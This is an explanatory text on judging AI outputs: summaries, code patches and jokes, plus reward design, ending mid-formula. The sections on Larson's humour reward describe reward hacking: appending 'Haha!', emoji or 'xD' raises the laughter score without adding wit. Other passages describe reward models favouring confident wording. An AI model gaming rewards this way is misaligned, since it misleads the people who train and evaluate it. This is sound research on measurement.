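People do overlook errors when they judge a text. Hosking and colleagues had language models from 2023 write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in several styles, including a cautious one and an assertive one. Crowdworkers, who were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, marked specific errors in each text. The researchers themselves carefully checked 300 of the texts. The table shows the share of texts, excluding refusals, in which each group found an error. "Misrepresents the request" includes getting the article wrong in a summary.

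| Style | Factual error: crowdworkers | Factual error: researchers | Misrepresents the request: crowdworkers | Misrepresents the request: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive texts, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' figures are rough because they come from 300 texts, about 60 for each of five styles, and the researchers knew what they were looking for. The cautious texts also tended to be shorter, with fewer facts to get wrong. Still, the two groups' error rates move in opposite directions, which is hard to explain unless assertive wording makes people less likely to notice mistakes.

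Asking about each quality separately doesn't fully solve this. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer to a different prompt. The raters rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, although its facts were no worse. Their general impression of the answer had affected their ratings of its factuality. This is a limitation of any separate ratings, including those of Liu and colleagues, and of the rubrics that some developers now use as rewards.

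Overall scores reflected factual errors even less. When a different group rated the quality of 900 texts, refusals to answer lowered the scores far more than factual errors or misrepresentations did. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68, though this may be because better texts sound more assured. A reward model trained on such scores is likely to favour confident wording, as many do.

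### Testing the reader instead

Another approach is to test what people can do after reading only the summary. *Summarization from Medical Documents* (2005) calls this extrinsic evaluation, while intrinsic evaluation judges the text itself. In one version, some judges read the source, others read the summary, and all answer the same questions about the source. The summary is then judged by what its readers learned, so fluent writing counts only if it helps them learn.

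In *Is Summary Useful or Not?*, Pu, Gao and Wan (2023) ran three such tests on 400 news articles, each with one human summary and eight from automatic systems. Participants answered questions about an article, chose topic labels for it, or rated how similar two articles were. A website recorded their answers and how long they took. No participant saw two versions of the same article, because remembering one would have helped with the other.

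Summaries were more useful for labelling topics and judging similarity than for answering questions. Systems working from a prompt alone, such as GPT-3, wrote more general summaries, which suited the first two tasks better than the third. These systems are old, but a summary can still be useful for one purpose and poor for another, so someone has to decide which tasks matter before using readers' success at them to judge summaries.

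The result also depends on where the questions come from. Pu and colleagues wrote one set from the human summaries and another from the full articles. Questions based on a human summary favour systems that select the same points as its author, while questions based on the article also cover points that its author left out. Readers may answer some questions correctly from what they already know. The test also doesn't measure whether the summary was pleasant to read or conveyed the tone of the original. Stiennon and colleagues used a less laborious version, in which labellers wrote down what they took a summary to mean before they saw the post. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post might have missed.

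Reader tests can also miss false statements. Suppose readers of the library summary answer four questions and only one concerns the reopening. Someone who believes the museum story but gets the rest right still scores 75%, because the score averages all four answers. If no question mentions the reopening, the same reader can score 100%. To catch such errors, a test needs questions about each claim in the summary as well as the main points of the source. It should also penalise a wrong answer more than "I don't know", since a reader who knows something is missing can go back to the original.

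## How can code and technical help be judged?

Code is easier to judge than a summary because a computer can run it. Unit tests, small programs that check whether code produces the expected output, catch many mistakes that a reader would miss. But they cover only the cases someone thought of, and code that passes them can still be hard to maintain, so project maintainers reject many changes that pass every test. For technical questions, choosing the right test also requires knowing what the person asking wants.

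### Running both programs on the same inputs

A tester can check a Python rewrite of a Java program by running both on the same inputs and treating the Java program's outputs as correct, so nobody has to work out the right answers by hand.

The comparison covers only the inputs that the tester tries. Suppose a shop's program halves amounts in whole pence. For a sale of 7 pence, whole-number division gives 3 in both Java and Python. For a refund, stored as −7, Java rounds towards zero and gives −3, while Python's `//` rounds down and gives −4. If one transaction in 1,000 is a refund of an odd amount, a test of 100 randomly chosen transactions will miss the difference about 90% of the time. The tester would need about 3,000 transactions for a 95% chance of finding it. Someone who knows both languages would try a negative odd number and find it immediately.

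The comparison also passes mistakes copied from the original. If the Java program charges the wrong tax, a faithful copy will too.

*FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, quotes a benchmark task that illustrates how much detail a fair comparison needs. The model has to write a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. A hidden checker compares the replacement with the original on empty networks, isolated nodes, nodes of mixed types and several other cases, and requires the replacement to be at least 5,000 times as fast. The instructions even mention that Python treats the number 1 as equal to True.

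That checker doesn't test readability. Someone who moves a program from Java to Python usually wants Python programmers to be able to change it later, and a line-by-line transcription that keeps Java's conventions could match the original on every input and still be very hard to work on.

### Finding out what the pip user wants

Suppose someone asks why Python can't find `requests`, a package they installed with pip. The computer may have two copies of Python, and pip may have installed the package for the one they aren't using. Or they may have installed it in a virtual environment, a separate set of packages for one project, and forgotten to turn it on. A tester can set up both situations on clean machines, follow the answer's instructions on each, and check whether Python finds the package.

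The command `python -m pip install requests` would usually pass that check in both situations, because it installs the package for whichever copy of Python the user is running. In the second situation, though, it puts the package outside the project the user had chosen to keep separate. This is fine for running a script once, but not if a colleague has to rebuild the project next year.

If the tester knows which of these the user wants, a program can easily check where the package ended up. Otherwise, the best reply may be a question, such as how the user started Python. A test that inspects the machine after one reply would mark that question as a failure. To give it credit, the test needs a second turn in which a person or program supplies the missing fact.

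### What maintainers reject

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, published a study of how often experts would accept code that passes automated tests. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 open-source Python projects. For each issue, a model writes a patch (a change to the project's code), and an automated grader runs unit tests on the changed code.

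METR recruited four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, who decide which changes their projects accept. They reviewed 296 pull requests, or proposed changes, that AI models had written for 95 of the issues. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. For each pull request, the maintainers decided whether they would merge it into the project and, if not, gave their main reason.

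The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches without being told that their projects had already merged them, and accepted only 68%. METR treated the shortfall as noise in the maintainers' decisions and divided every acceptance rate by 0.68. If the maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is therefore 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

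On average, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the test score before this adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards. Together, these gaps imply that about 58% of the AI patches passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

The size of the adjusted gap is uncertain. The 68% figure is based on only 47 human patches, so its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The gap would be about 16 points at 55% and 30 points at 81%. Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that the maintainers' inconsistency reduces acceptances of AI and human patches by the same proportion, which may not be true.

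The direction of the gap was partly a result of METR's scoring method. METR counted every patch that failed the tests as rejected, so before the adjustment the maintainers' acceptance rate could not have been higher than the test score. To check this assumption, maintainers looked at 31 failed patches covering 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue. But METR did not pick those patches at random, and if the tests reject good patches more often than this sample suggests, the true gap is smaller.

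Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the issue or broke something else in the project, errors the tests were meant to catch but missed. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. Maintainers accepted hardly more patches from Claude 4 Opus than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the newer model's failures were milder, in that the patch passed the tests and fell short only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mostly improved on code quality. GPT-5's code quality was much worse than that of the Anthropic models.

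In the APPS experiment, students with ten minutes per program approved many that failed the benchmark's tests. In the maintainer study, the tests were the weaker proxy and human judgement was stricter. The results differ because of who was judging and what they knew. A maintainer knows the project's conventions and will have to keep working with the code. The maintainers in this study also knew that nearly every patch they reviewed had passed an automated check, so they could concentrate on what such a check leaves out.

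METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. Each had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after a reviewer's comments, and better prompting might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. The study also covers only part of one benchmark, and much stronger models have appeared since. It is unclear whether the gap between test scores and acceptance is narrowing. Acceptance rose more slowly than test scores across the five models, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR left out GPT-5, which, when released, was not the best model on the benchmark.

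### Turning style into checks

Programs can test some of what maintainers complain about. In *SWE-IF*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to break a programmer's overall impression of code into parts a computer can measure. They began with more than 800 rules from Ruff, a tool that checks Python code for style and common mistakes, and narrowed them to 30 instructions, adding some about documentation outside the code. One limits line length, another limits the number of branches in a function, and a third sets a format for comments. Each instruction has a small program that returns pass or fail.

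They added five of these instructions to each of 2,195 problems from two existing benchmarks, BigCodeBench for everyday programming and LiveCodeBench for contest problems, and tested 31 language models. When all five instructions came in one prompt, no model followed all of them on more than 46.75% of the everyday problems or 40.95% of the contest problems. Although none of the instructions concerned what the code should do, adding them reduced correctness by about 6% on average. OpenAI's o4 mini solved 81% of the contest problems without instructions, but 68% after receiving all five one at a time.

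The researchers then compared these measurements with language models' ratings on the coding part of Chatbot Arena, which rest on more than 800,000 votes. They combined the two scores as

α · (instruction-following) + (1 − α) · (correctness)

and looked for the α that best matched the ratings. For example, o4 mini solved slightly more of the everyday problems than Claude 4 Opus, 52.3% to 51.1%, but it was worse at following a single instruction, 84.8% to 88.8%. At α = 0.4, Claude comes out ahead by 66.1 to 65.3.

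On both benchmarks, a mixture of the correctness and instruction-following scores matched the ratings better than either score alone. For everyday problems, the best α was 0.4 when the researchers measured linear correlation and 0.7 when they compared only the models' rankings. Instruction-following alone predicted those rankings better than correctness alone did. For contest problems, correctness was the better single predictor.

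Some improvement from mixing was bound to appear, because setting α to 0 or 1 gives the single scores back, so the best mixture can't do worse than either of them on the same data. Zhong and colleagues report a clear margin, but they chose α using the same language models on which they measured the match, and a fresh set of models would be a better test. An α of 0.4 also doesn't mean that voters give instruction-following 40% of the weight, because the two scores vary by different amounts from one model to the next. Most of the voters had probably never asked for 88-character lines. The instruction-following score more likely helps match their votes because models that follow such instructions well also follow the ones people do give.

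Zhong and colleagues also point to Copilot Arena, where programmers choose between two suggested snippets as they work. Its rankings of language models correlate weakly or even negatively with scores on popular test-based benchmarks. Tests miss much of what a programmer wants, such as a small edit that fits the surrounding code. But a programmer who picks a snippet at a glance may also prefer the one with a hidden bug, so the disagreement alone doesn't show which measure is wrong.

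### Feeling faster and being faster

People can misjudge how much they have benefited from technical help. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 experienced developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mainly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

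Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. Beforehand, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' predictions were further off, with economists expecting a saving of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would take longer, and their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they misjudged how much time AI would add or save. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They used fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may be part of why it felt quicker.

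The trial is better evidence about self-reports than about AI tools. Its 16 participants worked on large projects they knew very well, where an assistant helps least, and the 95% interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues thought AI tools could substantially speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

The slowdown has probably not lasted. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. Those ten finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits in 4% less, although both 95% confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the real savings were probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Other developers refused to take part, and some participants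 worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made their hours hard to count. METR concluded that the design no longer gave a reliable answer.

Asking people is easier, but their answers are hard to trust. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent believed AI made them three times as fast. The median answers to questions about the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. For example, a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour has saved a lot of time on something the project may hardly need. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they remembered the first trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. Two of them had public work that METR could examine, and METR judged that both had exaggerated.

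METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that gave every participant the same task. They had eight hours of working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster, and METR randomly assigned each of them one of two AI models to use. Those with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The measure of success is the script's running time, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's impression. But nobody worked without AI, so the pilot doesn't show how much either model helps compared with none.

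Time saved in writing code can also be lost in reviewing it. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied records of software work at 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but not all of the gain reached the firms' software output. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Careful expert judgement is evidently scarce, which is a reason to want tests that come closer to it.

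### Repairing the tests

Many existing tests measure even correctness poorly. In 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and found design faults and contamination, meaning that models had seen some of its material in training. It recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of the harder benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation.

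An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then examined each flagged task in detail, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 as broken. Software engineers, working five to a task, classed 249 as broken. Some tests require details that the prompt never mentions, so they reject working code. Others check too little and accept incomplete fixes. Some prompts are misleading, and some leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably guess.

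The errors therefore both raise and lower scores. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can contribute at most 70 percentage points, so at least ten points of the 80.3% came from broken tasks.

Cognition has tried to build maintainers' judgement into a benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The maintainers divided their criteria into blockers, which would stop them from merging a change, and lesser points of quality. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. The zero score prevents neat comments from making up for a serious bug, as they could under a plain average.

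Unit tests check most of the behaviour, and other methods cover what they miss. A patch must include its own tests, which the grader runs on the original, faulty code. They should fail there if they detect the bug. Another check limits which files the patch may touch and how much it may change. When tests are too rigid, a language model adjusts details in them, such as function names, to fit the new code. An LLM judge assesses readability and similar qualities against written criteria.

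One task asks for a single function to print all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each long warning and printed the remaining lines directly to the error stream. The output was correct, so comparing outputs could not have revealed the problem. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line of each long warning would go there. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch failed.

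LLM judges have biases, and written criteria can have gaps. To find these flaws, each task's author tries to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution, then writes a valid but unusual one to see whether the grader wrongly rejects it. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer grading errors than SWE-Bench Pro, though the announcement uses this figure in one place for wrongly accepted patches only and in another for wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected patches together.

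FrontierCode 2.0, which Cognition released in October 2026, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on requirements that the prompt doesn't state but a careful programmer would infer, such as fixing the same bug in neighbouring code. Unlike the unfair requirements that OpenAI found, a model can discover these from the project's code. A model answering the pip question could also discover unstated requirements if it could inspect the user's computer.

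| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |

These are average scores, not the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. A patch that clears every blocker can still lose points for quality, so the share of patches that clear every blocker is at least as high as the average score. The models that scored within seven points of each other on the earlier version are more than 20 points apart on the new one, which suggests that the added requirements measure something the old ones largely missed.

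Maintainers' decisions aren't a perfect standard either. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, and Cognition says its reviews often found subtle cases that the original change handled wrongly. In one project, an AI agent checking the benchmark found a security hole in code the maintainers had already accepted.

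## How can a joke be judged?

Human judgement is closer to the true objective for jokes than for code, because a joke that makes its audience laugh has worked, whereas code can crash after a reviewer approves it. However, people disagree about jokes so much that one person's verdict poorly predicts another's reaction. Researchers also nearly always collect ratings or choices rather than measuring laughter, and a joke that someone rates highly when reading alone may not get a laugh in company.

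### Whose amusement, and where

Live comedy depends on more than the words. Zribi, Cafiero and colleagues (2026), in *Timing In stand-up Comedy*, detected laughter in recordings of 90 stand-up specials and compared 24 topics. Comedians moved less during topics that got more laughs (a correlation of −0.75), perhaps because they stand still before a punchline. Someone rating a transcript would not see how the comedian moved or hear the audience laugh. The study's database of speech, movement and laughs could be used to test whether transcript ratings predict laughter, but it doesn't include any ratings.

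Who tells the joke can matter too. *Not Human, Funnier* (2026) compared an AI stand-up act that joked about being a machine with one that told ordinary human jokes. Nearly half of the participants criticised the second act for imitating a human. A machine's line about gulping down terabytes would make little sense from a person. But the two acts told different jokes, so we can't tell from the interviews how much of the reaction was due to the teller and how much to the material.

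Jokes written for live performance may also do badly in print. *HumorGen* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained to write jokes. Further training on 998 jokes by a stand-up comedian cut its rating from 1,084 to 653, which corresponds to winning about 8% of contests against the earlier version. Ajayi and Mitra think the comedian's jokes depended on live delivery. But an LLM judged the contests, so a human audience might have liked the retrained model's jokes better.

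People can also laugh at things a developer wouldn't want to reward. *Engagement Undermines Safety* (Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues, 2025) found that jokes with stereotypes or toxic content got average humour scores 10% to 21% higher than other jokes did from automatic scorers, one of which was trained on Reddit votes. In a separate set of satirical headlines, stereotypes were up to 10% more common among those that people found funny, so the scorers' preference may come partly from human taste.

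### How often people agree

For *HumorGen*, three people compared 60 pairs of jokes without knowing which model had written each joke. Ajayi and Mitra report 31.7% agreement, or 19 pairs, which apparently means that all three made the same choice on those pairs. If they had picked between the two jokes at random, all three would have agreed on 25% of pairs on average.

We would expect three people chosen at random to all agree 31.7% of the time if, in each pair, 65% of people preferred the same joke. Two people would then agree 54.5% of the time. A judge that always picked the more popular joke would match the majority of the three on only 72% of pairs, because a majority of three often differs from the wider public. The LLM judge matched the majority on 58.3%. Ajayi and Mitra call this well above chance, but with 60 pairs the 95% interval runs from about 46% to 70%, which includes the 50%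 expected from guessing.

*HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) ranks language models by how funny their jokes are, using LLM judges. To check the judges, three people compared 90 pairs in which both jokes were reasonably funny. Their agreement was 0.416 on a measure called Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The chance level comes from shuffling all the labels in the dataset, so it depends on what the labels are. If raters record only "first joke" or "second joke", two shuffled labels differ about half the time, and an alpha of 0.416 means that two people agreed on about 71% of pairs. But *HumorRank* describes its labels as the winning models. If nine models won equally often, two shuffled labels would differ 8/9 of the time, and raters who chose by tossing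 a coin would get an alpha of about 0.44. The published alpha of 0.416 could therefore mean moderate agreement or almost none.

The two LLM judges had an alpha of 0.505 with each other, and the main judge agreed with the three people about as much as the people agreed among themselves. Ajayi and Mitra take this as support for the judge, but it is weak support if the people hardly agreed.

Larger datasets can establish what a crowd prefers even when individuals differ. *The New Yorker* runs a weekly contest in which readers write captions for a cartoon. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022) uses more than 114 million ratings of about 1.5 million captions, an average of about 76 per caption. Each rating is "funny", "somewhat funny" or "unfunny". *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) mentions a later collection with 250 million ratings. In the example where 65% of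 people prefer one joke, a majority of three voters would pick the favourite 72% of the time, but a majority of 101 voters would do so over 99% of the time.

According to *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo identified the funnier of two captions about 70% of the time. This result measures agreement with crowd ratings, which are much more stable than one reader's choice.

Average ratings don't show which jokes divided their readers. For the contest described in *SemEval 2021 Task 7*, Meaney, Wilson and colleagues (2021) had 20 people aged 18 to 70 rate each of 10,000 short texts. The competing systems were good at detecting humour but worse at predicting which texts would divide the raters.

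### Models with similar tastes

In *Cards Against Humanity*, a party game, players complete a prompt with the funniest of several answer cards, many of them rude. Fettach and colleagues took 4,947 rounds from an online version in which a player had chosen from ten cards. Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 each played every round twice, with the cards in a different order the second time.

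| Comparison | Same card chosen |
|---|---|
| Random choice and the player | 10% |
| A model and the player | 13% to 18% |
| Two different models | 21% to 45% |
| The same model, with the cards reordered | 50% to 63% |

Models can agree with each other more often than with human players without misjudging human taste. If the most popular card in each round attracted 20% of players, two models that always picked it would always agree with each other but would match a given player only 20% of the time. The dataset has just one player per round, so it can't show how often two players would agree.

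Fettach and colleagues tested a simple baseline that ignored the prompt and picked the card that had won most often in other games. It matched the player's choice 19.1% of the time, more often than any of the models did. However, the baseline had learned from 84,110 rounds of players' choices, while the models had no examples.

Some of the overlap in the models' choices had little to do with whether a card suited the prompt. A formula that used only a card's topic and position predicted between 17% and 36% of a model's choices. DeepSeek tended to choose the third card and Grok the last. Every model except GPT-5.2 chose bodily humour and sexual themes more often than players did, and all five chose politics and identity less often. Fettach and colleagues suggest that safety training discourages some of the game's humour, but their experiment doesn't test this.

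Training or ranking models with an LLM judge could reinforce tastes that people don't share. *Does Bigger Mean Funnier?* (Agrawal and Mamidi, 2026) compared jokes that five Qwen3 models generated on 50 themes. An automated judge ranked the models exactly by size, while human judgements showed no significant overall difference. People did prefer the largest model on themes where they agreed with one another (p = 0.039), so the judge may have exaggerated a real difference. The order and length of the jokes also influenced the judge much more than they influenced people.

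### Trying to reward banter automatically

In *Comedic Fool's Gold*, Larson (2026) tried to make a model good-humoured in ordinary conversation without live human judges. The policy, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, worked with a larger model on office tasks such as sorting a supply closet. The larger model's messages sometimes included teasing, complaints or jokes. The policy's instructions were to reply naturally and didn't mention being funny.

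Larson first tested a reward for replies that were surprising but still made sense. A model predicted an ordinary reply and one with a twist. An embedding model then turned both predictions and the actual reply into lists of numbers, which are close together for texts with similar meanings. The actual reply passed if it was far from the ordinary prediction and closer to the one with a twist.

Larson shuffled the words of real replies to see whether nonsense could pass the surprise test. Thirteen of 50 shuffled replies passed, compared with 12 of 50 witty ones. A fluency score separated the shuffled text from real text perfectly, but a test combining surprise and fluency rejected some witty replies too. It also failed other checks, and Larson never trained a policy on either version.

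The reward that Larson did use relied on an audience model, which continued the conversation as the other participant. If L is the logarithm of the probability that its response begins with laughter, the humour score for a turn is

max(L + 18.4, 0) / 18.4

and T is the average over the policy's turns. Adding "Haha!" to the policy's reply raised L by an average of 6.36 nats, which multiplies the probability of laughter by about 580. If that probability had been one in a million, it would become about one in 1,700. The addition would raise the turn's humour score by about 0.35 without making the reply any wittier.

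Laughter from the partner also inflated the score. The policy's next turn scored about 0.10 higher after the partner had laughed, so removing laughter only from the policy's replies solved only part of the problem. Larson therefore removed laughter from both speakers' turns in the copy that the audience model read. "Haha!", "lol" and several similar additions then had almost no effect, but three emoji and the emoticon "xD" still raised L by 4.4 to 5.6 nats.

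These attacks were Larson's own tests, not strategies the policy discovered. In about 150,000 saved turns, the policy rarely used the four additions that still worked. Some of the effect might be realistic, since laughter can amuse people, but the experiment didn't test that.

Larson trained the policy in three successive runs, using the corrected audience score in the last. The evaluation combined several measures into one score for each conversation:

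C = F · (1 − S) · (1 + 0.5T) · B

F is the share of replies that stay on topic, and S measures repetition. B is 0 if any reply contains Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters or text between asterisks, and 1 otherwise.

After the final run, C averaged 0.742 over 1,000 conversations, compared with 0.652 for the original model. Conversations scoring zero fell from 184 to 110, which accounts for about two thirds of the gain. T rose by 0.0092, below the target of 0.015 that Larson had registered in advance. Two further evaluations gave 0.0148 and 0.0086, also below the target. A rise of 0.0092 in T can account for only about 0.003 of the 0.090 gain in C, so nearly all of the improvement came from the other measures.

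Giving humour more weight hadn't helped much either. It made up 60% of the training reward in the second run, but T rose by only 0.0032. No person rated the trained model's conversations, so we don't know whether the model became funnier or less funny.

Larson also tried a scorer trained on *New Yorker* caption ratings. It learned to rank new captions, but in conversation its rankings correlated negatively with the audience model's. Larson reviewed some of the disagreements and more often preferred the audience model's choice. One person's taste is weak evidence for either scorer, but the disagreement shows that a measure of caption humour may not work for banter.

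### Telling the same joke again

In 2023, Jentzsch and Kersting asked ChatGPT for a joke 1,008 times, and over 90% of the responses were one of the same 25 jokes. If those 25 were equally common, someone who asked for ten jokes would have about an 80% chance of getting at least one of them twice.

A reward that scores each joke separately can't detect repetition, because a joke gets the same score however many times the policy has already generated it. A policy gets the highest average score by always producing the highest-scoring joke. A KL penalty preserves some variety, but small differences in score can still have a large effect. Suppose two jokes start out equally likely and score 5.0 and 4.9. With a penalty coefficient of β = 0.02, the best policy produces the first joke about 148 times as often as the second. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) makes the same general point that each output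 can score well while the collection loses variety, so a test has to examine many outputs together.

Scoring each joke separately for originality isn't enough to produce good jokes. *Generating the funniest joke with RL according to GPT-4.1* (agg, 2025) describes training a small Qwen model on scores from GPT-4.1. When GPT-4.1 rated only how funny each joke was, the Qwen model repeated classic jokes. When the rating also covered originality, the model turned to absurd stories with "bonus jokes" at the end. GPT-4.1 rated these highly, but the author found them much less funny.

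Human preferences can also contribute to repetition. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that labellers favour text to which a pretrained model assigns high probability, even when the answers are equally correct. A reward model that learned this preference perfectly would still push a policy towards conventional answers. But in the paper's own experiments, some fine-tuned models varied more than the target data, and further fine-tuning could bring variety closer to the target whether there was too little or too much.

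Newer models still write repetitive jokes. In *Persona Generators* (2026), jokes from standard prompting methods clustered around skeletons, atoms and a snail walking into a car dealership. Having the model write as a wider range of characters made the jokes more varied.

*Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) suggests that models can produce more variety than they usually do. In about 1.1 million poems from 16 open models, requests for common forms and subjects gave repetitive results, but the most unusual requests produced variety close to that of human poets. This supports asking for something unusual when requesting jokes, though jokes may behave differently from poems.

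A developer could also compare each joke with a large collection of existing ones. *Navigating the Joke Space* (Amir, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) measured originality against a million Reddit jokes. Its best combined measure had a correlation of 0.40 with originality ratings from three comedians. Rewarding originality measured this way could discourage copying, but a policy could still keep telling the same original joke unless the reward also compared its jokes with one another.

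### Modelling an audience

Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *Imfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, propose predicting what a particular audience prefers instead of seeking one standard of funniness. They used a language model to describe how jokes differed within pairs that people had judged, then reduced these descriptions to 17 features, such as wordplay, exaggeration and a clear punchline. For a new pair, the language model compares the jokes on each feature, and a simple regression predicts the audience's choice from these comparisons.

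They tested this on three datasets, one each from Reddit votes, paid raters recruited through Scale AI, and their own website, Humor Arena, where they collected 2,543 comparisons. The table shows how often the model predicted the human choice. Guessing at random would be right 50% of the time.

| Trained on | Tested on Reddit | Tested on Scale AI | Tested on Humor Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83% | 52% | 51% |
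| Scale AI | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| Humor Arena | 61% | 61% | 77% |

The model trained on Reddit was almost useless on the other datasets, which supports the case for treating audiences separately. But the Scale AI model did better on the other two datasets than on its own, so different tastes can't be the whole explanation. Some of the Scale AI comparisons may have been harder, or their labels less consistent. The datasets also contain different jokes, and Reddit votes depend partly on how many people saw a post. A stronger test would be to show the same jokes to two audiences, train a model on each audience's judgements, and check whether each model predicts its own audience better.

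Comparing jokes directly also worked better than scoring each one separately, the way a reward model does. Separate scoring was only 45% to 63% accurate within the three datasets.

Tikhonov and Ivanov used their model to enter MWAHAHA, a joke-writing contest at SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions. For each prompt, language models wrote 50 candidate jokes, and the preference model picked one after filtering. The organisers supplied no labelled jokes, and the entrants couldn't use feedback from the trial round as planned, so they chose jokes using the preferences of Humor Arena's visitors. The contest had a different audience, because it took votes from paid raters and from anyone on its website.

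The entry ranked first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish. However, Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues (2026) report in *SemEval-2026 Task 1* that their own baseline, Gemini 2.5 Flash with simple prompts, tied for first in every part of the contest. The rankings therefore don't show that modelling an audience made the jokes funnier.

Deciding who belongs to an audience is also difficult. Fettach and colleagues found no clear differences in how well models matched players of different backgrounds, but they had data on only 824 players and could have missed smaller differences. Even a well-chosen group contains people with different tastes, so training on its pooled choices loses information about individuals.

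Jester, an older joke recommender developed at Berkeley, takes a more personal approach. Its users rated jokes from −10 to 10, and the system was designed to use those ratings to recommend jokes to people with similar tastes. *SimBench* (2025) uses a version of this data with 136 jokes, 7,669 volunteers and an average of 779 ratings per joke. A joke-writing model could learn about each user in the same way, but it would need enough feedback from that person and a record of the jokes it had already told them.

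## What can serve as a reward instead of a learned preference score?

Developers can reward a model for passing an automated check, for meeting written criteria, for scoring well on a reward model that must generate reasons for its scores, or for what later happens to the user. Automated checks have greatly changed training in mathematics and programming. The other rewards can be used for tasks that no program can check, but someone still has to decide what counts as a good answer, and the model can still learn to exploit gaps in that definition.

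In 2024, Karpathy remarked that nobody had convincingly done large-scale reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain. His remark is now out of date for tasks with checkable answers, but it still fits jokes, summaries and ambiguous questions fairly well. Developers train models on those tasks too, but the reward usually comes from a judge's opinion.

### Rewards that a program can check

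DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, made verifiable rewards famous. DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero directly from a pretrained model, without supervised fine-tuning. The model wrote a group of solutions to each problem, and simple rules gave credit for a correct final answer and for setting out the reasoning in the required format. For programming problems, the rules ran tests. The GRPO algorithm then gave each solution an advantage

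A = (R − group average) / group standard deviation

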